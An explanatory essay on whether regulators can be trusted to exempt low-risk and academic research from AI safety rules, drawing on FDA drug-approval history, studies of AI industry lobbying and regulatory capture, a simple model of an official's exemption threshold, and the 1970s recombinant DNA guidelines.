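# Whether governments can be trusted to exempt low-risk and academic research from AI safety rules

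## The question and what trusting a regulator involves

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official rules that governments use to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the few companies that can afford to build them. The requirements range from mild ones, such as publishing a safety plan, to strict licensing, under which nobody may train or release a certain kind of model until a government approves it.

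Most AI research is far from the frontier. A doctoral student who trains a small network to count cells in microscope images threatens nobody, and requiring her to apply for a licence would delay her work by months and protect no one. People who propose AI rules therefore commonly promise that the rules will bind dangerous work and spare low-risk and academic research. The general principle is proportionate regulation, whose demands rise with the risk of the activity. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) relies on this principle to defend two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. He points out that the drafters limited both to companies spending more than $100 million on training so that small startups would not need to worry about them.

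It is easy to write a promise to exempt low-risk and academic research into a bill, but other people have to keep it later: the agency staff who read the applications, the university lawyers who decide how much caution is enough, the judges, and the legislators who amend the law after the next scare. The question is whether researchers with harmless work should expect these people to leave them alone, and whether everyone else should expect these same people to notice when work that looks harmless is not.

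### Three ways to draw the boundary

A research exemption frees research, or some class of it, from some or all of a rule's requirements. An exempt project may still have to register, keep records or report accidents. Lawmakers can define the exempt class by size or purpose, or let an official decide each case.

A size boundary usually counts money or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its great advantage is that a researcher can work out before she starts whether the rule applies to her. But compute is only a stand-in for danger, and a poor one for some dangers. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of what people can do with AI that needs little computing power, compared the compute behind harmful campaigns with the compute behind ordinary academic and business work. It found that a single academic experiment uses enough to generate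 hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a threshold low enough to stop propagandists would stop academics too. This is a serious problem for limiting harms that small models can cause, but it doesn't undermine size thresholds for harms that only the largest models could cause, which are the ones SB 1047 and RAISE were meant to address.

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on a system's purpose to determine whether it is high-risk, and it has exemptions for research. Purpose works less well as a test once researchers put a system built for an experiment online, because anybody can then use it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act therefore exposes researchers to compliance duties and liabilities that the exemptions appear to lift. The paper suggests workarounds, such as releasing only a model's weights (the numbers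 it learned in training) instead of a complete system, or restricting use through a licence, but acknowledges that they offer limited legal certainty.

An official who examines each project can consider details that a number or a stated purpose misses, but the review takes time and the researcher cannot predict the result. American law also imposes procedural checks on such officials, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines what those checks would mean for AI. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires public notice before a new rule. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews important rules before they take effect. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people. The paper concludes that Congress would have to make exceptions to all three, both for model licensing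 and for a research classification regime. An agency with these exceptions could act quickly, but outsiders would lose some of their usual chances to object beforehand.

The choice of boundary also tends to determine who applies it. Exemptions based on a number or a purpose suit self-classification, where the researcher or firm decides whether its own work is exempt. With case-by-case judgement, the government decides.

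### Two kinds of error

Whoever decides which projects are exempt will sometimes be wrong, in one of two directions. A false positive is a low-risk project treated as risky, and so delayed, burdened or stopped. For example, a university group that posts a diagnostic system online with its paper, so that others can check the results, might take on duties written for commercial suppliers. The extra paperwork is easy to see, but the chilling effect, in which people abandon or avoid lawful work because they fear a rule or cannot predict how officials will apply it, may do more harm. That harm is hard to see because nobody records the experiments that cautious supervisors talk students out of.

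A false negative is a risky project that is treated as low-risk and so doesn't get the scrutiny it needs. A 2023 forum post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicts that this could happen when companies present a new, more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid the cost of a new certification. The post cites the precedent of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing submitted for approval as a variant of an existing airliner.

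With a given test, a government can exempt fewer dangerous projects only by regulating more harmless ones. Lowering a compute threshold, for example, brings more of both under the rules. Only a better test, or a better-informed person applying it, reduces both errors together. Any claim that an exemption works therefore needs to count both the dangerous projects it exempted and the harmless ones it failed to exempt. A regulator that reports only the dangerous projects it caught leaves out part of this record.

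### Four predictions inside one word

"Trust" in this setting bundles together four predictions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

One is that lawmakers will draw the boundary well. A bill now before the US Congress, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, shows how hard that is. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The summary lists no exemption for research. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six listed traits, including the capacity to automate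 AI research. The sponsors had said in their press release that existing models can already do that. They may intend this breadth, since they want frontier development to stop. But the ban on possession would, on its face, also cover a university group that holds such a model to study its faults. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency and still wants one, also opposes the bill as going too far in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026).

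Another prediction is that officials will apply the boundary evenly, treating similar projects the same way whether they come from a famous company or three people at a provincial university. Even a well-drawn boundary doesn't guarantee this.

Trust also means expecting someone to revise the line between exempt and regulated research as evidence changes. An amount of compute that only frontier projects use one year may be ordinary for a university project some years later. Conversely, a technique once thought safe sometimes turns out to have dangerous uses.

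The last prediction is that someone will correct individual decisions that were wrong. If an agency wrongly refuses an exemption, the researcher knows it and has good reason to complain. If the agency wrongly grants one, the researcher has no reason to object, and the people at risk may never hear of it. An appeals process open only to applicants will therefore correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful exemptions.

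### Sceptics and advocates

Sceptics of AI regulation mostly argue about the second, third and fourth predictions, complaining that regulation in practice departs from what its advocates design. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), makes this case through short invented scenes. In one, a fictional AI safety agency again denies two researchers computing power for "a zero-risk interpretability experiment" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model) and gives no reason. Meanwhile, defence contractors and large AI companies get enormous training runs approved, because the drafters wrote the forms around requests like theirs and these applicants have known the officials for years. No one in the scene set out to obstruct safety research. One character explains that the agency grew out of a coalition with incompatible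 aims and now has procedures instead of goals, and the experiment does not fit the procedures.

1a3orn offers these scenes as patterns and does not forecast that each will come true, but does expect more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. For real evidence, 1a3orn and the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok both cite the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 American law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before approving projects. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that environmentalists won the powers they had asked for and then watched the law become a barrier to clean energy. Tabarrok says it has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not high-speed rail. 1a3orn is more guarded, and says that "many" comparable renewable projects lack the exemptions. Tabarrok attributes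 the result to governments' incentive to favour small, well-organised groups. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of another organised group, over the public's.

A commenter on the post, tlevin, answered that Tabarrok had shown at most that governments regulate badly by default, not that advocacy for particular rules does harm. To use NEPA as a guide to AI, tlevin wrote, Tabarrok would have to show that such failures are more relevant or more numerous than successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. That seems right about frequency, since a single case chosen for its failure cannot establish how often exemptions go wrong. NEPA still matters here because it shows that exemptions can go to the applicants with the best lobbyists rather than those with the least harmful projects.

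Salib, who calls himself sceptical of AI regulation in general, makes a related reply to critics who say that the bills he defends have vague terms, that enforcers lack resources and that compliance burdens small firms most. Without calling these criticisms wrong, he objects that they turn into complaints one could make about any law, so they cannot by themselves justify rejecting these bills.

The advocates' main answer is that doing without a regulator also requires trust. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter cousin_it asked Tabarrok why anyone who thinks governments are too short-sighted to handle existential risk would leave it to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms handle the future better than politicians do, because an asset's price reflects what it will earn later. His example was a farmer about to retire, who does not ruin the soil because that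 would lower the farm's value. This example fits damage to the owner's own property, but it does little to show that firms would avoid harming strangers, and Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. If no official may judge whether a project is dangerous, every developer classifies its own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, put the advocates' position more starkly in the same discussion. He wrote that regulation often misfires, but that worlds without any regulation of artificial general intelligence are "even more doomed". Richard Ngo answered that he had seen little writing from advocates on how capture might make AI risk worse. He added that rules strong enough to satisfy the most worried people could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments handled the technical problem worse than companies would. The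 two also disagree about how likely disaster is without rules, and studying agencies won't settle that. Kokotajlo thought some elaborate proposals were better than a plain pause and easier to pass, but conceded that they were also "more complicated and easily corrupted". A research exemption has the same weakness, since it makes the rule fairer but also more complicated, and gives companies a reason to describe their work as research.

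One response is to choose rules that depend less on the regulator's judgment. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) covers light measures such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the compulsory publication of safety plans. Dickens, who would like a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, judges these measures modestly good and strong ones a lot better. He doubts that AI companies would regulate themselves sensibly, and calls their track records unpromising. Although he does not make this point, few of the light measures require an official to decide in advance whether an experiment is dangerous, so few need a carefully drawn research exemption. Stronger rules require more trust in the regulator, but on Dickens's account the weak ones can do little about the worst risks.

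Weak rules may not stay weak. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at a free-market institute in Florida, fears overreach, a regulator's use of its powers beyond their purpose or legal limits. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) describes how China began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, then added security assessments for public generative AI in 2023. By his account, regulators ended up withholding approval until a model satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel would keep government testing voluntary. Dickens hopes that light rules will similarly grow into strict ones, but he found mixed evidence that small rules lead to large ones. The most rigorous study he could find, from 1983, is weak evidence about legislatures because it concerns the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request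 become more willing to agree to a bigger one. China's experience is more relevant, but it is one case, from a state without the independent courts that might have held the regulator to its original task.

### What the public expects

Americans are wary of both the government and companies when it comes to AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that 67% of them had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

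| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the two parties' supporters switched positions. Many respondents seem to have been judging whoever held office. A research exemption has to survive changes of administration, so a researcher who trusts today's officials still has to ask what later officials could do with the same powers.

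Low confidence has not made people want fewer rules. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in October, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. When asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. These surveys asked about regulation in general, so they are not direct evidence of whether an agency would treat a university laboratory fairly.

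### What to ask of any exemption

Both camps argue mostly from general tendencies, and a tendency cannot tell a researcher whether to rely on a particular clause. Five questions about the clause itself get closer:

- **Who draws the line?** A legislature, an agency and a committee of scientists know different things and answer to different people.
- **Who applies it?** It may be the researcher, her university or a government official.
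- **What does each error cost the person who decides?** Someone who suffers for one kind of mistake and never for the other will lean accordingly.
- **Who can appeal?** A refused applicant may have a route to a second opinion, and so may a member of the public who thinks an exemption was a mistake.
- **How does the line move?** Some rules have a review date or a named body with the power to amend them, while others wait for a new statute or a disaster.

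## Why agencies make exemptions too narrow or too loose

An official deciding whether a university project is exempt from an AI safety rule can let the work go ahead or hold it for a full review, and either choice can be a mistake. Her decision will depend on how likely she thinks harm is and on how each mistake would affect her personally, which can be very different from how it would affect everyone else.

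### A model of the official's choice

Let p be the probability that the project causes harm, h the cost of letting a dangerous project through, and d the cost of delaying a harmless one. Passing the project has an expected cost of p × h. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × d, since the delay is needless only if the project was harmless. An official who wants to keep the expected cost down therefore holds the project when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

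p > d / (h + d)

If a missed danger does society 100 units of harm and a needless delay does 5, an official should hold a project when its risk exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. She should pass a project with a 2% risk and hold one with a 20% risk. But if nobody complains about delays, a needless one might do the official herself only 0.5 units of harm. If a missed danger still does her 100, her threshold falls to 0.5% and she holds both projects. If a powerful industry makes trouble for her whenever she delays its work, a needless delay might do her 50 units of harm, which raises her threshold to 33%, and she passes both.

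| Cost of a needless delay to the official (a missed danger costs 100) | Threshold | Project with a 2% risk | Project with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, the same as the cost to society | 4.8% | Pass | Hold |
| 0.5, because nobody complains | 0.5% | Hold | Hold |
| 50, because of industry pressure | 33% | Pass | Pass |

These numbers are illustrative. The official's threshold depends only on the ratio between the two penalties, so protecting her from blame for a disaster raises the threshold, as does punishing her for delay. If she can share responsibility with a committee, and her penalty for a missed danger falls from 100 to 10, her threshold rises to 33% even though her penalty for a delay is still 5.

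The same official can also apply different thresholds to different applicants. If a large company can do her 50 units of harm over a delay and a small laboratory can do no more than 0.5, she will approve the company's project at a 20% risk and hold up the laboratory's at 2%. The exemption is then too loose for the company and too narrow for the laboratory, which is roughly what happens in 1a3orn's invented scene about the two interpretability researchers.

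The model leaves out several influences on officials. A reviewer who trained as a scientist may hate obstructing good work even when nobody would find out. Courts can overturn a refusal, which makes careless refusals riskier for officials, at least when the applicant can afford to sue. Legislators can question officials about either kind of mistake or rewrite the law. In principle, h and d could include all of these influences. In the model, the official also knows p and has only two options, but real officials often don't know p, and they can ask for more information or attach conditions.

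### Blame for disasters and blame for delay

The longest-running argument about whether officials behave this way concerns American drug regulation. A company can't sell a prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Around 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, blocked the sedative thalidomide because she thought the testing was inadequate. Reports then arrived from Europe of deformed babies whose mothers had taken it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. An official would be unlikely to receive a medal for approving a useful drug six months early.

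Thalidomide reached some Americans through a research exemption. The law let "qualified" investigators test unapproved drugs, and in practice nobody supervised the tests. The political scientist David Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it early in pregnancy. Most of this looks more like marketing than research, but the exemption covered it.

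Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to submit a plan before testing a drug on people and to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. Using figures from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how that number depended on the size of the market, then projected the relationship forward. The projection implied that without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) each year after 1962. They actually introduced about 16.

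Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, which might have justified losing them. Committees in California and Illinois kept lists of drugs that the states would pay for. If the FDA had been filtering out useless drugs since 1962, the committees should have accepted a larger share of the newer ones, but they didn't. Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave some hint of improvement, but he judged it too weak to rely on. He concluded that the amendments worked much as an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have, and that the net loss to consumers equaled a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

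Peltzman's result is evidence that false positives can be expensive, but much weaker evidence that fear of blame causes them. The new law required more proof, and Peltzman attributes the decline in new drugs to the cost of supplying it, so the decline would have happened even if the FDA had no fear of blame. The 1973 paper also leaves out safety. Peltzman attempted a safety estimate in a longer study, but Seidman calls that part of the analysis "highly speculative".

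The FDA and its allies attacked Peltzman's work at Senate hearings in 1973. They said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which his model already allowed for, and that he should have counted only the really important new drugs, whose number had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. The chairman, Senator Gaylord Nelson, kept demanding that he name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but said that he wasn't a pharmacologist, and that his case depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that without a list he had no case. Defenders of research that never happens face this difficulty in practice, because they can't name what was lost.

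The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and America drug by drug and identified specific drugs that Americans could not get. The FDA took his work seriously. FDA staff told Seidman about one official who could block heart drugs alone, distrusted anything companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Management then removed the bottleneck, and in 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. Officials can therefore correct excessive caution, but here it took an expert with a list of specific products already on sale in another country.

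The most direct testimony about blame comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s. He said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had "not even attempted to count them", but that he couldn't find one in the agency's whole history about a failure to approve. Schmidt had an interest in complaining about Congress, but his claim was easy to check. By contrast, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that pressure from industry was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups.

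The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has a theory that can accommodate both views. His book *Reputation and Power* (2007) argues that the FDA's power over drug companies rests largely on its reputation for protecting patients and getting the science right. Officials with a reputation to protect will fear whichever mistake their audience is likely to notice, which is usually a bad approval. "Drug Kingpin," a hostile review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that regulators who care about esteem will therefore delay anything that makes them vaguely uneasy.

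But sometimes an agency's audience notices delay. Carpenter studied what happened as the FDA neared the deadlines Congress had set for reviewing drugs. He told Harvard Magazine, for *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and that fear of their criticism can lead reviewers to approve drugs wrongly. In his model, doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the error. Patients can have a similar effect when they organise. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that officials mostly err towards refusal, but it makes an exception for AIDS patients, who were vocal enough to cause the agency some trouble over drugs it withheld.

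AI research has few equivalents of those patients. If an agency stops an experiment on how models work, the people who would eventually have benefited don't know it. The researchers do, but there may be only a few of them. Blame is therefore probably even more lopsided for research than for drugs, except when the applicant is a company with investors.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the standard explanation for exemptions that are too loose, although it began as a theory of rules that are too strict. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms use regulation to keep newcomers out, for example by supporting licensing requirements. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review used a much wider definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, successful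 lobbying by universities for a research exemption also counts as capture.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture more narrowly, as policy that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad exemptions that officials write without any help from companies, which are mistakes, and good exemptions that companies persuade officials to adopt.

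David Moss and Daniel Carpenter complain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that because every regulatory decision favours somebody, it is always easy to conclude that whoever benefited arranged it. One example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which scholars had long treated as a classic case of established broadcasters shutting out competitors. When Moss and a co-author examined the record, they found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter also quote Dal Bó's judgement that evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture "is scarce".

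They also distinguish "strong" capture, which makes a regulation so bad that the public would be better off without it, from "weak" capture, which leaves the regulation worth having but doing less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is rare. A safety rule may still be worth keeping if a company gets its research exemption widened a little, but if the exemption grows until the most dangerous projects qualify, the rule may do nothing except create paperwork for everyone else.

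Moss and Carpenter also think Stigler's version of capture has become less common. They say firms now put more effort into weakening rules, which they call corrosive capture, than into building barriers against competitors. For research exemptions, corrosive capture would tend to produce false negatives, while Stigler's version would produce false positives among smaller rivals.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

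Wei and colleagues interviewed American and European policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think industry had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared this influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

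Several of the tactics the experts described involve exemptions. A former congressional staffer mentioned exemptions for particular companies. A European researcher described attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became involved with the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. The interviews are good evidence about which tactics are used, but not about how often they work. The experts also had little to say about how officials apply exemptions, because in early 2024 none of the governments concerned was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI.

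Two later studies looked at documents instead. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, often alongside the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and they regard the situation as an emergency. But the articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, where one would expect to find lobbyists, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. By Moss and Carpenter's standard, they have catalogued attempts at influence but not shown which attempts changed a rule for the worse.

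*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the written comments that anyone may send to a US agency when it proposes a rule or asks for information. The study set aside more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, and analysed 2,664 longer ones on 40 federal AI proposals and requests. One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over information. Businesses sent more of the longer comments than any other group, but in comments of equal length, universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles.

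Comments are only one way to influence an agency. Companies also have lobbyists, private meetings and congressional testimony. Tran and colleagues counted the comments people sent but did not measure what officials did with them. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Some found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another looked at 854 federal rules and found that when agencies cited a comment, they changed nothing in the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Its explanation was that agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court.

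These studies show that AI companies try hard to shape the rules, but not that officials have granted unjustified research exemptions as a result.

### Why large companies lobby better than laboratories

A company that wants a loophole is more likely to get it than a university that wants a clear research exemption. Suppose a vague exemption costs each of 2,000 laboratories $5,000 a year in legal advice and lost time, and saves one company $10 million a year. The totals are the same, but the company can justify employing several people full-time to defend the vague wording, while no laboratory will spend more than $5,000 trying to change it, and each would be happy to let the others pay. University associations are supposed to solve this problem, but they also have to lobby about research budgets, student visas and taxes.

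Industry also lobbies on AI far more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count that found industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That same year, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings about AI with senior members of the European Commission. Companies can also hire people who already know the officials. One expert expected industry to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of their connections. Two of the European experts said that large corporations have more control than small firms over what trade associations say.

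Academics also have a conflict of interest. Research on large models needs more computing power than most universities own, so many researchers depend on companies for access or funding. In 10 of the 17 interviews, experts named academia as a channel of industry influence. A professor who argues for an academic exemption may be sincere but still rely on computing credits from a company that wants the exemption to be wider.

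Large companies sometimes want stricter rules, for the reason Stigler gave. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a safety filing that takes $2 million of staff time is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that established AI firms can gain market share this way, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a milder version, in which a large company asks the government to require what it already does, so that only its competitors' costs go up. Such a rule could hurt small laboratories even though nobody had them in mind.

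There is also evidence against this worry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competition in recent decades. Its greater concern is that other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, might also try to sway a regulator. Two of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that AI companies were seeking such barriers. One said that developers had nothing to protect because their products were not yet a commercial success, which is no longer true. The other said that a training run that costs a billion dollars is already a high enough barrier to newcomers. That remains a good argument about frontier models, but it doesn't apply to university groups that study smaller ones.

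### Mission and budget

Some pressures come from inside the agency. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus try to enlarge their budgets, and that legislators find it hard to stop them because only a bureau's staff know its real costs. On this theory, the head of an AI agency would dislike broad exemptions because they reduce the workload that justifies hiring more staff.

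The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than size, and may refuse extra work that doesn't fit what their staff see as the agency's mission. If the staff of an AI agency saw their job as preventing catastrophes, they might be glad to exempt a student who uses AI to count cells, so they could concentrate on frontier models. If they saw their job as making sure everyone filed the correct forms, they would have no reason to exempt her.

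Carpenter's view of the FDA is closer to Wilson's. He told Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, that the power-hungry FDA is a myth. By his account, the agency's officials mostly seek new powers that they expect to help them protect the public, and they disagree among themselves about what the agency can credibly do. This is one scholar's judgement about one agency, but he had studied it for years, and it counts against the assumption that regulators always want more to regulate.

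Agencies are more likely to regulate badly when legislators give them conflicting missions. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling, is a well-known example of regulatory capture. Christopher Carrigan's research, summarised by Moss and Carpenter, found that industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected politicians also pushed it in industry's favour and gave it potentially incompatible aims. AI officials may well face a similar problem. A White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI lists innovation, governance and public trust as priorities, and tells agencies to lessen "the burden of bureaucratic restrictions". Officials applying a research exemption under instructions like these could justify either a generous reading, on grounds of innovation, or a strict one, on grounds of governance.

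### Staff and skill

An official who weighs both mistakes properly will still make wrong decisions if she can't tell which projects are dangerous. Suppose half the projects she sees have a 1% risk and half have a 9% risk. With the social threshold of 4.8%, a skilled reviewer would pass the first group and hold the second. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has to treat every project as having the average risk of 5%, so she will hold them all. If three-quarters of the projects have a 1% risk and the rest have a 9% risk, the average is 3%, and she will pass them all. Lack of skill can therefore make an exemption too narrow or too loose, depending on the mix of projects.

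*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) provides some evidence about whether the US government has the people it needs. It identifies 45 separate requirements in two executive orders and a statute that gave federal agencies duties concerning AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public records in late 2022 and could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of them. One requirement was to publish a plan that covered, among other things, the agency's approach to regulating AI. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish one hadn't done so.

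The search covered only public documents, so it may have missed work that agencies did but did not publish. That would explain little where the requirement was to publish something. A more serious limitation is that most of the duties concerned the government's own planning and use of AI, and an agency that fails to list its software might still review research competently. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and to vague instructions that often left it unclear which agencies had to comply and what counted as AI. A research exemption would raise the same questions about definitions, and more people would have reason to dispute the answers.

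The duties have changed since then. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations have issued major new guidance on how agencies should govern their use of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A Stanford institute followed up in January 2025 with *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance*, which examined newer requirements, such as appointing a chief AI officer at each agency. The 40% figure describes how agencies handled an earlier set of rules in 2022, so it would be unfair to quote it as the government's current record.

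The shortage of specialists is harder to fix with a memorandum. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, von Knebel points out that companies pay more than regulators can and that the usual ways of borrowing expertise have drawbacks. For example, staff on loan from a company may be influenced by their job prospects there.

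Capture is also harder to diagnose when agencies depend on companies for information. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty, who showed that when a subject is complex enough, regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest can make decisions that favour industry, simply because they have to get their information from business. Such regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

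An agency that can't judge projects itself may look for someone to share the responsibility. The FDA used outside advisory committees, and Seidman quotes an FDA official who said the purpose was "widening the base of decision-making", because the responsibility was too heavy for an agency to bear alone. A committee can bring in knowledge that the staff lack, but it also means that no single person takes the blame for a bad approval. Letting researchers classify their own work is cheaper because the agency doesn't have to hire anyone, but it leaves the decision to people who know the project best and want it to go ahead.

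## Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 to 1982

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, imposed strict safety rules on recombinant DNA experiments, which were then new. Five years later it exempted most of the work those rules covered. This precedent is encouraging for researchers who hope for a workable exemption from AI safety rules, although NIH took two and a half years to first relax the rules, and the danger from the experiments turned out to be small.

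Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. A bacterium that receives the human gene for insulin, for example, can produce insulin. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, biologists worried that somebody might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into an infectious one. They had no evidence that this would happen and no good way to estimate how likely it was.

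### From Asilomar to the first guidelines

Scientists themselves raised concerns about recombinant DNA research. Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that participants at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy's panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that NIH set up a committee to write guidelines, and that experts from around the world meet. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous.

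NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent most of 1975 turning this agreement into detailed rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalls that the committee's chairman phoned him in December to report that the rules were ready. The chairman returned dejected and told his colleagues that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. No law required one, and many scientists resented it. Fredrickson thought a hearing was the only way to calm people down and prepare for the criticism that would follow any decision.

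The guidelines relied on two kinds of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air, like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant choosing a host organism that was unlikely to survive if it escaped. The usual host was E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, and some riskier experiments required specially weakened versions of it. NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

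At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply.

### Two and a half frozen years

Within six months, Fredrickson wrote, the guidelines clearly needed revision. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had promised to revise the guidelines often but had set no procedure for doing so, and they stayed "practically frozen" until the end of 1978.

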